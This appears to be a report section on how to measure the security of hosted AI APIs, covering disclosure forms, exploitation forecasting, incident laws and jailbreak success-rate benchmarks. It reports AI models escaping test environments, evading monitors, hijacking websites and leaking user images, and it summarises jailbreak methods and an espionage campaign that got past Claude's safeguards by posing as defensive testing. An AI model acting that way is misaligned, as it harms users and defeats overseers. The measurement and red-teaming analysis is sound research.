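A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on models from five companies may have to complete five different forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

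The study groups the difficulties into five problems:

- researchers can't easily find the right channel
- it is unclear what each channel accepts
- forms ask for different information and often omit details that engineers need, such as the model version
- recipients rarely pass reports on to other affected companies
- few systems warn researchers about material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

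FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to address them. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can fill up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, and the researcher can send it to several companies and databases at once or download it.

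Some of these ideas come from earlier work that Piao and colleagues cite. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed extending coordinated disclosure from security to problems such as bias and misuse. The same year, Longpre and others called for a safe harbour for people who test AI systems. A 2025 proposal included standard reports, legal protection and a way to relay reports along the supply chain.

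Legal protection is still uneven. Among the policies that mention AI flaws, 67% include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. FLARE-AI can't fill that gap, because submitting a form doesn't stop a company from suing. Longpre and colleagues have no results yet on whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It stores no reports by default, so it doesn't create a central record that outsiders could use to compare providers' fix times.

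### From a good policy to a secure service

The argument that a provider with a good disclosure policy will suffer fewer successful attacks needs several premises:

1. People who find serious flaws report them to the provider.
2. The policy accepts the kinds of flaw that attackers would use.
3. The provider repairs reported flaws before attackers find them.
4. The repairs leave attackers with noticeably fewer ways in.

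Payment and legal protection should make people more willing to report flaws, but only if they know about the programme and someone reads their reports. Reading the reports has become harder. Hale (2026) writes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports. A provider that receives ten times as many reports may have a less useful programme than before if reports of invented flaws delay its review of real ones.

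A more basic limit is scope, since some attacks don't exploit a flaw in the service. The criminals in Microsoft's Azure case used keys that customers had exposed on public websites, so there was no such flaw for a researcher to report. A provider with an excellent bounty could still lose customers' data this way.

A written commitment also doesn't guarantee prompt repair. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and Anderson had earlier told several commercial language-model vendors about an attack that used invisible characters. The pair received little response, and most vendors did not fix the problem at the time. Even a clear deadline can be missed. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 announcement that some serious flaws it had reported to other organisations were past its own 90-day limit and still unpublished.

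It is also uncertain how much each repair helps, since reports of old flaws in OpenBSD declined slowly. According to Piao and colleagues' summary of the research, bounties for ordinary software increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than internal security work. That is a good reason to run a bounty, but finding more flaws may not reduce later breaches if the software contains many more flaws than researchers find.

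Comparing providers with and without bounties would not settle the matter, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose there are 200 providers, and attackers concentrate on the large ones:

| | Breached, with a bounty | Breached, without a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Large providers | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Small providers | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All providers | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

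Providers with bounties have fewer breaches than those without in each size group, but more overall, because most of them are large and large providers have more breaches. A customer who looked only at the totals in the bottom row might conclude that bounties make services less safe.

Adjusting for size could create the opposite error. A company that runs a bounty probably also employs more security engineers, keeps better logs and tests its code more thoroughly. If those practices prevented the breaches, the bounty would still predict security, but a provider that copied only the bounty would gain little. Features of good policies also tend to occur together. Policies that mention AI flaws are about twice as likely as others to state response times (65% against 31%) and much more likely to offer a safe harbour, so a study would have trouble separating the effects of these features.

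Piao and colleagues leave the effect of policy design on reporting and repair to future work, and their study provides no evidence that a better policy leads to fewer later incidents. They did date 205 changes to AI-related rules at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025, which could support a first test. A researcher could compare each vendor's incidents before and after a change, which would remove fixed differences between vendors, such as line of business. But 70% of the policies' mentions of AI date from 2023 and 2024, when AI use and attacks on AI were both growing quickly. Incidents could have risen after a policy change because the product had many more users, so the test would also need usage figures and a more complete record of security breaches than news reports provide.

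## Data on actual attacks

Records of attacks are closer than bounty reports to what a customer wants to predict, because they show which flaws attackers have used rather than which ones they could use. Security companies have collected such records for installed software for years, and researchers have tested severity scores against them. For hosted APIs, most of the evidence is in providers' logs, and outsiders see only the parts that providers choose to publish.

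### Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA has published its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue since November 2021. It adds a flaw if the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and users can do something about it, such as install a patch. The last condition would probably exclude a flaw that a provider had already fixed on its own servers. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* that such constraints can keep dangerous flaws off the list.

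VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploitation, keeps a larger catalogue. It gathers evidence from other organisations and runs "canaries", vulnerable machines it puts on the internet to see who attacks them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. In the same period, Flashpoint added 239 flaws to its own catalogue and CISA added 82, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. Attackers used 61 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws against its canaries, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. So a flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

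A longer list also reflects where people look for exploitation. A third of VulnCheck's additions were in content management systems, mostly in plugins for the website software WordPress. Patchstack and Wordfence, two firms that assign identifiers to flaws in those plugins, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495. No comparable outside firm monitors activity inside a model provider's gateway.

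### How EPSS forecasts exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, publishes new scores every day. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the third version works.

The outcome data come from companies that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published. For each flaw, the system collects 1,477 inputs, including its vendor, type, age and CVSS components, whether exploit code is public, whether hacking tools include it, how often people mention it on Twitter, and whether CISA has listed it. A program then builds a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws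 by a sequence of simple questions, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. Together, the trees give each flaw a probability.

The sensors count every attempt, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. They also can't distinguish criminals from researchers. EPSS therefore forecasts attempts rather than the successful attacks a customer wants to forecast.

EPSS's developers measure its performance by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers later tried to exploit, and recall is the share of all flaws attackers tried to exploit that EPSS had flagged. The fourth version dates from March 2025, and the figures for it below come from *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that now maintains the model.

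| Rule for flagging a flaw | Share of flaws flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS v3, 0.36 or higher (December 2022) | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| CVSS 9.7 or higher (December 2022) | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| EPSS v4, threshold set to match the recall of CVSS 7 | 6% | 47% | about 75% |
| CVSS 7 or higher (compared with v4) | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |

The last two rows mean that, for every 1,000 published flaws, a team following CVSS would fix 507, including about 30 that attackers tried to exploit, while a team following EPSS would fix 60, including about 28 that attackers tried to exploit.

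The third version was also well calibrated. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. The score was low partly because attacks were rare. Attackers tried only about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04.

The current version of EPSS is the fifth, released on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a summary score for how well each version ranks flaws, on which random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model would get 1. On the same data, the fifth version scored 0.633 and the fourth scored 0.514. Individual flaws' EPSS scores can also change a lot between versions. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* reports that one flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on release day, so anyone tracking a product's EPSS scores over time needs to allow for a break in June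 2026.

### Independent tests of EPSS

All of those figures come from people who build the model. Outsiders have found it less accurate, partly because they used a different criterion.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% by each score and counted how many of those flaws CISA listed over the next 180 days. Of the 38,368 flaws from March to December 2025, CISA later listed 40. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of them and the top 5% by CVSS included five, while a random 5% would have included about two. CISA later listed only 11 flaws from the first quarter of 2026, of which the top 5% by EPSS included three and the top 5% by CVSS included four.

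Many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8, so the score alone often couldn't determine which ones made the top 5%. In the 2025 group, a publication-date tie-break filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. With the best choice among the tied flaws, CVSS would have caught nine, well short of EPSS. In the 2026 group, it could have caught anywhere from one to five, so that result doesn't favour either system.

The study's forecasts also came too late for many flaws in the 2025 group. Of the 132 flaws that CISA listed within about seven months of publication, 92 (70%) were already on the list by day 30, the forecast date. Martinuz and Ceravolo left these out because there was nothing left to predict.

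Koscinski and colleagues, in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), checked the past EPSS scores of 1,226 flaws on CISA's list. Only 19.9% had reached a score of 0.5 in any monthly reading before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score at all. They concluded that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor. That seems too harsh, since 0.5 is a very high threshold for a 30-day forecast when attackers try only a few per cent of flaws in a month. A flaw with a score of 0.2 would already deserve a team's attention. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because changing the threshold can't fix them.

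Flaws in hosted APIs usually have no EPSS score. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the first version of EPSS was a formula anyone could apply in a spreadsheet, but since the second version it has scored only published CVE records. Under OpenAI's policy, most flaws in the company's servers don't get a CVE identifier, so EPSS can't score them. It also can't score flaws that have an identifier but no published record. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known flaws of this kind on 5 October 2026.

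### Allodi and Massacci's case-control study

CVSS measures severity, but many organisations use it to decide what attackers are likely to exploit. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested this use with a case-control study, a method doctors had used to link smoking to lung cancer. In medicine, such a study compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Here the cases were flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. The controls were random samples of other flaws, matched to the cases on characteristics that might distort the comparison.

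The raw counts already show the problem. Allodi and Massacci treated a score of 6 or higher as a warning.

| | Exploited, according to Symantec | All flaws in the US database |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or higher | 1,005 | 27,884 |
| Score below 6 | 272 | 21,715 |
| Total | 1,277 | 49,599 |

The warning flagged 79% of the exploited flaws, but also 56% of all flaws. About 3.6% of the flagged flaws had been exploited, compared with 1.3% of the rest. After controlling for other characteristics, Allodi and Massacci estimated that patching by CVSS score alone would reduce risk by about 3%. Adding evidence that exploit code was public or that criminals were selling it could raise the reduction to up to 60%. Symantec's data included 76% of the flaws in exploit kits, which are ready-made attack packages sold on the black market.

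Symantec's data omitted attacks targeted at particular companies and did not record how often attackers used each flaw. The study also used an older version of CVSS. But more recent data show a similar result. Empirical Security's *Performance* reports that from January to May 2026, a threshold of 7 flagged 50.5% of flaws and caught 76.8% of those that attackers tried to exploit. That is about 1.5 times as many as random selection would catch, compared with 1.4 times in 2013.

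A severity score is useful for judging how much damage a flaw could do, but it is little better than chance at predicting which flaws attackers will use. Public exploit code and black-market sales are much better predictors.

### Published and exploited flaws in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the number of published CVEs rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by 10%. The ratio of the second number to the first fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

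The figures imply about 450 newly exploited flaws in the earlier half-year. If exploitation had grown in line with publication, there would have been about 650 in the first half of 2026, nearly a third more than the 495 that VulnCheck found. For a vendor with average flaws, an increase from 20 published flaws to 29 would have raised the expected number of exploited ones only from 0.37 to 0.41. A raw count of published flaws from 2026 therefore can't be compared with an older one as a sign of danger, even if the vendor's publication policy stayed the same.

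The 1.4% is the number of flaws first known to be exploited in the half-year, 495, divided by the number published in it. People often misread it as the share of new flaws that attackers exploited. According to the full version of Garrity's report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Without them the ratio is at most 1%. That figure will rise as evidence arrives, since attackers often take months to use a flaw and defenders take longer to notice.

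Growth in publication also depends on who counts. Flashpoint recorded 21,667 disclosures in the same half-year, up only 8%.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with the help of AI, and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. These flaws seem no more attractive to attackers than others. This is an early finding, because the strongest bug-finding models were available for only part of the period, as The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) points out.

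### Exploited flaws in AI products

Expel and VulnCheck count different things, so Expel's 4.2% for AI-related flaws can't be compared directly with VulnCheck's 1.4%. Expel accepts reports of attacks and CISA listings as evidence, but also vendor advisories, demonstrations of how an attack would work, and changes in EPSS scores. A demonstration shows only that an attack is possible, and an EPSS score is a forecast. Of the three Claude flaws in Expel's table, one had an EPSS score of 0.97%, and the evidence listed for another was a demonstration on GitHub.

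In the table, 33 of 770 flaws, or 4.3%, have evidence of exploitation. For each product, the number of such flaws equals the number Expel profiles, which is six for Langflow and three for each of the other nine products. The 4.3% figure may therefore partly reflect how many flaws Expel chose to write about, and it doesn't show that attackers prefer AI products.

VulnCheck's stricter count includes 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, ten of which attackers used against its canaries. The affected products include Langflow, Ollama, n8n and LiteLLM, which customers can run on their own machines, but no hosted model APIs.

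Some of these attacks reached hosted APIs indirectly. Intruders on VulnCheck's Langflow canaries collected stored credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. A catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities would list the Langflow flaw but nothing for the provider whose service the intruders could then use.

### Stolen keys and decoy servers

GitGuardian found about 1.3 million secrets for AI services, such as API keys, in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 81% in a year. The count measures the opportunity for theft rather than theft itself, since some of the keys no longer worked and thieves never used others. It also mostly reflects customers' carelessness. A provider could reduce the harm by scanning for leaked keys and cancelling them, but a popular provider would still have more leaked keys than an obscure one with worse security.

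GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoys that looked like Ollama servers. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) reports 91,403 attack sessions on them between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses accounted for 80,469 of these sessions, all within 11 days. Whoever used them sent harmless questions in the formats of more than 70 models, apparently to find badly configured servers that would pass requests on to a commercial API at the owner's expense.

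One operator may have been responsible for 88% of the sessions. If that operator had stopped, the count would have fallen by that much without any provider becoming safer. The decoys also imitated customers' servers, so they recorded nothing about attacks on the providers' own gateways. An outsider can't build a decoy of OpenAI's gateway that attackers would mistake for the real one. OpenAI could, but it would have to publish the results for others to use them.

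### Extraction campaigns

The clearest figures on attacks against hosted models are for model extraction, because providers have a commercial reason to publicise it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on its answers.

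| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy developer could easily exceed. Anthropic had to link them through shared payment details, shared IP addresses and similar patterns in their questions. A provider that didn't link them would have seen thousands of ordinary-looking customers and reported no campaign.

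Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which someone sent more than 100,000 prompts to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's total is about 160 times as large, but that ratio doesn't measure the models' relative safety from extraction. Anthropic counted three campaigns and Google one, and neither total shows how much ability the copied answers transferred. The number of exchanges measures the attackers' effort, and outsiders have no agreed measure of their success.

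### Providers' threat reports

Several providers also publish reports on misuse. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Most of these cases involve people who use a model to attack someone else. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), for instance, describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to do defensive testing, so the case counts as a jailbreak rather than a breach of Anthropic's systems, and it didn't put other customers' data at risk.

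These reports are useful case studies because they describe methods that other providers can look for. They are a poor basis for comparing providers because each company chooses which cases to publish, uses its own definition of a "network" or "campaign", and cannot report cases it never detected.

Public databases don't supply the missing data on attacks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several of them. The AI Vulnerability Database displayed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports, and focused on the development of models rather than their operation. The AI Incident Database, which Piao and colleagues used, was much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026. But its contributors are inconsistent about filling in optional fields, such as the attacker's intent, so researchers can't reliably separate attacks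 from other harms.

### What the law requires providers to report

Mandatory reporting could produce a fuller record. Three recent laws require some AI companies to report incidents, but each covers only part of what can go wrong with a hosted API.

| Law | Reporting duty began | Deadline for the first report | Does it reach a hosted API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | 24 hours | Usually only as part of a product, such as an app |
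| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | Yes, for serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, for a few extreme incidents |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of "products with digital elements" to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or of a severe incident affecting its security. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A service that customers reach only through an API isn't normally a product under the act, but the act does cover remote processing that a product needs to work, if the product's maker is responsible for it. A provider might therefore have to report an exploited flaw in servers that support its desktop app, but not one in servers that handle only API traffic.

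Standalone cloud services come under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting significant incidents. It is less certain whether a particular model API counts as a cloud service under that directive.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, however customers reach the model. The act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A leak of customers' prompts might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but a stolen API key probably would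 not. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific and gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and defines four kinds of critical safety incident that they must report. The closest to ordinary security is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury. The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of an entire model if nobody was hurt.

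For many customers, an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, matters more. It requires a provider that handles personal data on a customer's behalf to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. This covers a leak of patient records, which a hospital would fear most, but not jailbreaks, extraction, or the loss of data about companies rather than people.

None of these laws creates a public count of incidents for each provider. Companies report to authorities, who keep most of the details confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of anonymised, combined information. A regulator might eventually be able to test whether a security metric predicts incidents, but customers and independent researchers still could not.

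### Model misbehaviour and the number of runs

The largest incident count of 2026 is mostly unrelated to outside attackers. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping from test environments, getting around monitors and hijacking websites. The count included failed attempts and covered both internal tests and real use. Most incidents were not known to have caused real harm.

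In an outside attack, a person tries to make the service fail, and the provider's defences are supposed to stop them. In other incidents, the model itself takes the unwanted step, often while doing a task that someone legitimately gave it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes 19 such cases, documented by the UK AI Security Institute, in which models tried to compromise other organisations' systems during tests. A provider could have excellent key checks and tenant separation and still have many such incidents.

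Mills reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Those users lost confidentiality just as they would have in a break-in, so a customer would want to know about the leak. But there is no particular reason to expect a metric that predicts break-ins to predict this kind of leak, and a tester should record the two kinds of event separately.

The raw total is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. Mills notes that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a low rate can still produce a large count. Suppose one provider finds 20,000 incidents in 400,000 runs and another finds 40,000 in four million:

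20,000 / 400,000 = 5%

40,000 / 4,000,000 = 1%

The second provider has twice as many incidents but one-fifth the rate. If customers compared only the totals, each provider could look better by testing less.

Even the rate depends on which tasks the model was given. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but the company had designed the task to be impossible to complete without escaping. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower. Before anyone could use these counts to rank providers, the providers would have to publish rates for comparable tasks and report tests separately from live traffic.

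## Attack success rates and the cost of a jailbreak

Outsiders see few real attacks on hosted models, so most published figures about jailbreaks come from attacks that researchers stage. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed under a stated procedure. Two models' rates are comparable only if the testers used much the same procedure, and often they didn't. When the procedures differ, a customer can't conclude that a model with a rate of 2% is ten times as hard to misuse as one with a rate of 20%.

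### What goes into the rate

A tester has to make five choices:

- which harmful requests to use
- which attack to apply to them
- how many attempts to allow for each request
- who or what judges whether an answer counts as a success
- which system to attack, such as a bare model or a full API with its filters.

Suppose a tester picks 100 requests, makes ten attempts at each, and counts a request as a success if the judge flags at least one of the ten answers. If 20 requests succeed, the attack success rate is 20%, even if the judge flagged only 20 of the 1,000 answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because the rate usually measures the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attacks that worked.

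For hosted models, it matters a lot which system is tested. Running a model on a private machine tests only its trained refusals, while sending the same requests through the provider's API also tests the filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covers both and separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to customers.

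A model's settings can affect attack success rates as much as filters do. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* describes tests of 15 proprietary models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. For that model, the success rate of multi-turn attacks, which continue over several messages, was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off. A developer who builds on the API may choose the setting, and users of the finished product can't see which setting was chosen.

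### Repeated attempts

If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). Software can easily send that many requests through an API, so a very low success rate per attempt may give little protection against a persistent attacker.

Extra attempts also shrink the differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak gets help with chemical weapons in one attempt. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The table shows what the chances would be over more attempts if attempts were independent.

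| Attempts | 0.1% per attempt | 1.4% per attempt | 5.7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 51% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

After one attempt the higher figure is four times the lower, but after 50 it is less than twice as high.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. Requests differ in difficulty, and an average may include some that never work. If half of the requests have no chance of success and the other half have a 0.2% chance per attempt, the average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts at each request would succeed for only 43% of them. A provider may also notice the failed attempts and close the account. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt than on the first.

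Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the spread of difficulty across questions matters. They asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 the same 100 harmful questions under 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random. The success rate for single answers stayed at about 20% under most settings. When they counted a question as a success if any of 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose with the randomness. The more random settings lowered the chance of a harmful answer for many questions but raised it slightly above zero for others, and many of those others produced at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts.

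### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires both rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure what the tester says it measures.

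One of their examples of incoherence is a well-known paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts at each question, while the older one had a single attempt. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one. The higher success rate might equally reflect a better attack or more attempts.

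To test the effect of repetition alone, the researchers sent Llama 2 160 unmodified requests from another study, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on the same model, and many had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but anyone who claims that an elaborate attack works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

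Many of those 160 requests were also a poor test of safety. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any provider's policy would forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two did not. A model that answers such requests gets a worse score without being any easier to misuse.

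A judge's mistakes can create a difference between two equally safe systems. The measured rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches plus the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, each weighted by how common those answers are. In one of the paper's examples, half of each system's answers are truly harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates still differ by 14 points:

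| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

An earlier study found that its judges often classified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Testers could correct for such errors by measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model, but few do this.

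A single confirmed jailbreak still proves that the model can be jailbroken, and the provider can fix that jailbreak without knowing the overall success rate.

### How much the judge matters

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the answers in three ways. The simplest judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model that scored whether the answer was specific and convincing, following the instructions of an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT.

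Averaged over all attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% when judged by keywords, 20.0% by the classifier and 26.8% by the language model. The results differed most for an attack that uses less common languages. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by keywords (96.0%), 94 by the classifier (62.7%) and four by the language model (2.7%). This ranked it first of the eight attacks by keywords and by the classifier, but last by the language model. Of the 50 answers the researchers read, 31 only translated the request.

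Neither of the more careful judges was always stricter than the other. Another attack, DeepInception, never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded in 37.3% of cases according to the language model. The study doesn't have human labels for each answer, so its results don't show which judge was right.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts allowed. On one model, an attack that rewrites requests led DeepInception by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception could collect only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

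Judges may agree more about models than about attacks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) scored 79 models with both a keyword judge and a language model, and the two sets of success rates correlated at 0.86. A customer may therefore be able to rank providers roughly correctly with a crude judge, as long as the same tester ran the same attacks on all of them, but the percentages themselves would still be unreliable.

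Even a judge that reads the answer may not check whether it is correct. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge called SEAV that splits an answer into steps, looks each one up on the web and checks that they are in a workable order. On three of four public benchmarks, SEAV rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled answers that the benchmarks had counted as successes.

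Another test used 154 answers from models that had deliberately given false information instead of refusing. Five existing kinds of judge counted between 57.1% and 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks. SEAV did better but still accepted 42.2%, and nobody had checked that every answer was actually wrong. SEAV's verdicts on the benchmarks are therefore rough estimates too.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, report much higher accuracy for their own judge, which matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult answers. But they counted an answer as a success if it was complete, clear and on topic, even if it was incorrect. A fluent but useless recipe for a poison could therefore be a success under JailMeter's definition and a failure under SEAV's. Both definitions are reasonable. A provider checking whether its safeguards held should count the useless recipe as a success,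 while someone estimating the harm attackers could do should not.

An attack success rate also gives a trivial success the same weight as a serious one. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a jailbreak severity rating modelled on CVSS. The rating is based on how much ability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how wide a range of requests it covers and how easy it is to use. It could help testers decide which jailbreaks to count as serious incidents. But it describes jailbreaks already found, and the earlier evidence on CVSS gives little reason to expect it to predict which ones people will use.

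### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, try to deal with several of these problems at once. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Its testers put 264 harmful requests to each model, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first in plain form and then after applying known jailbreaks. They use the same judge both times and report the difference, which they call the Resilience Gap:

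Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

A model's record on plain requests is a poor guide to how it behaves under attack. Across eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The increase was largest for requests that the models usually refuse. It rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm.

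The baseline samples are small, however. Each kind of harm has 192 baseline answers, from 24 requests to each of eight models, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three answers. The testers also chose requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely and that most of the others had handled safely. This means an attack can have a visible effect, but the requests are not a random sample of what people ask.

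The benchmark includes error rates for its automated judge, which is unusual. Measured against human labels on 859 answers, the judge passed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Nobody can use these rates to correct the benchmark's scores, because they can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers under attack, even if all of them were harmless, but it flagged 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than average, perhaps because fewer of them were plain refusals.

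Maple and colleagues rely partly on relative grades to limit the effect of these errors. They divide each model's rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference model, and grade the model "Poor" if the result is three or more. False alarms can still distort this ratio. Suppose the reference model truly gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and another model 10%, five times as often. If the judge catches every unsafe answer but also flags a tenth of the safe ones, the measured rates are 11.8% and 19%. The second model's measured rate is only 1.6 times the reference rate, so its grade improves from "Poor" to "Fair".

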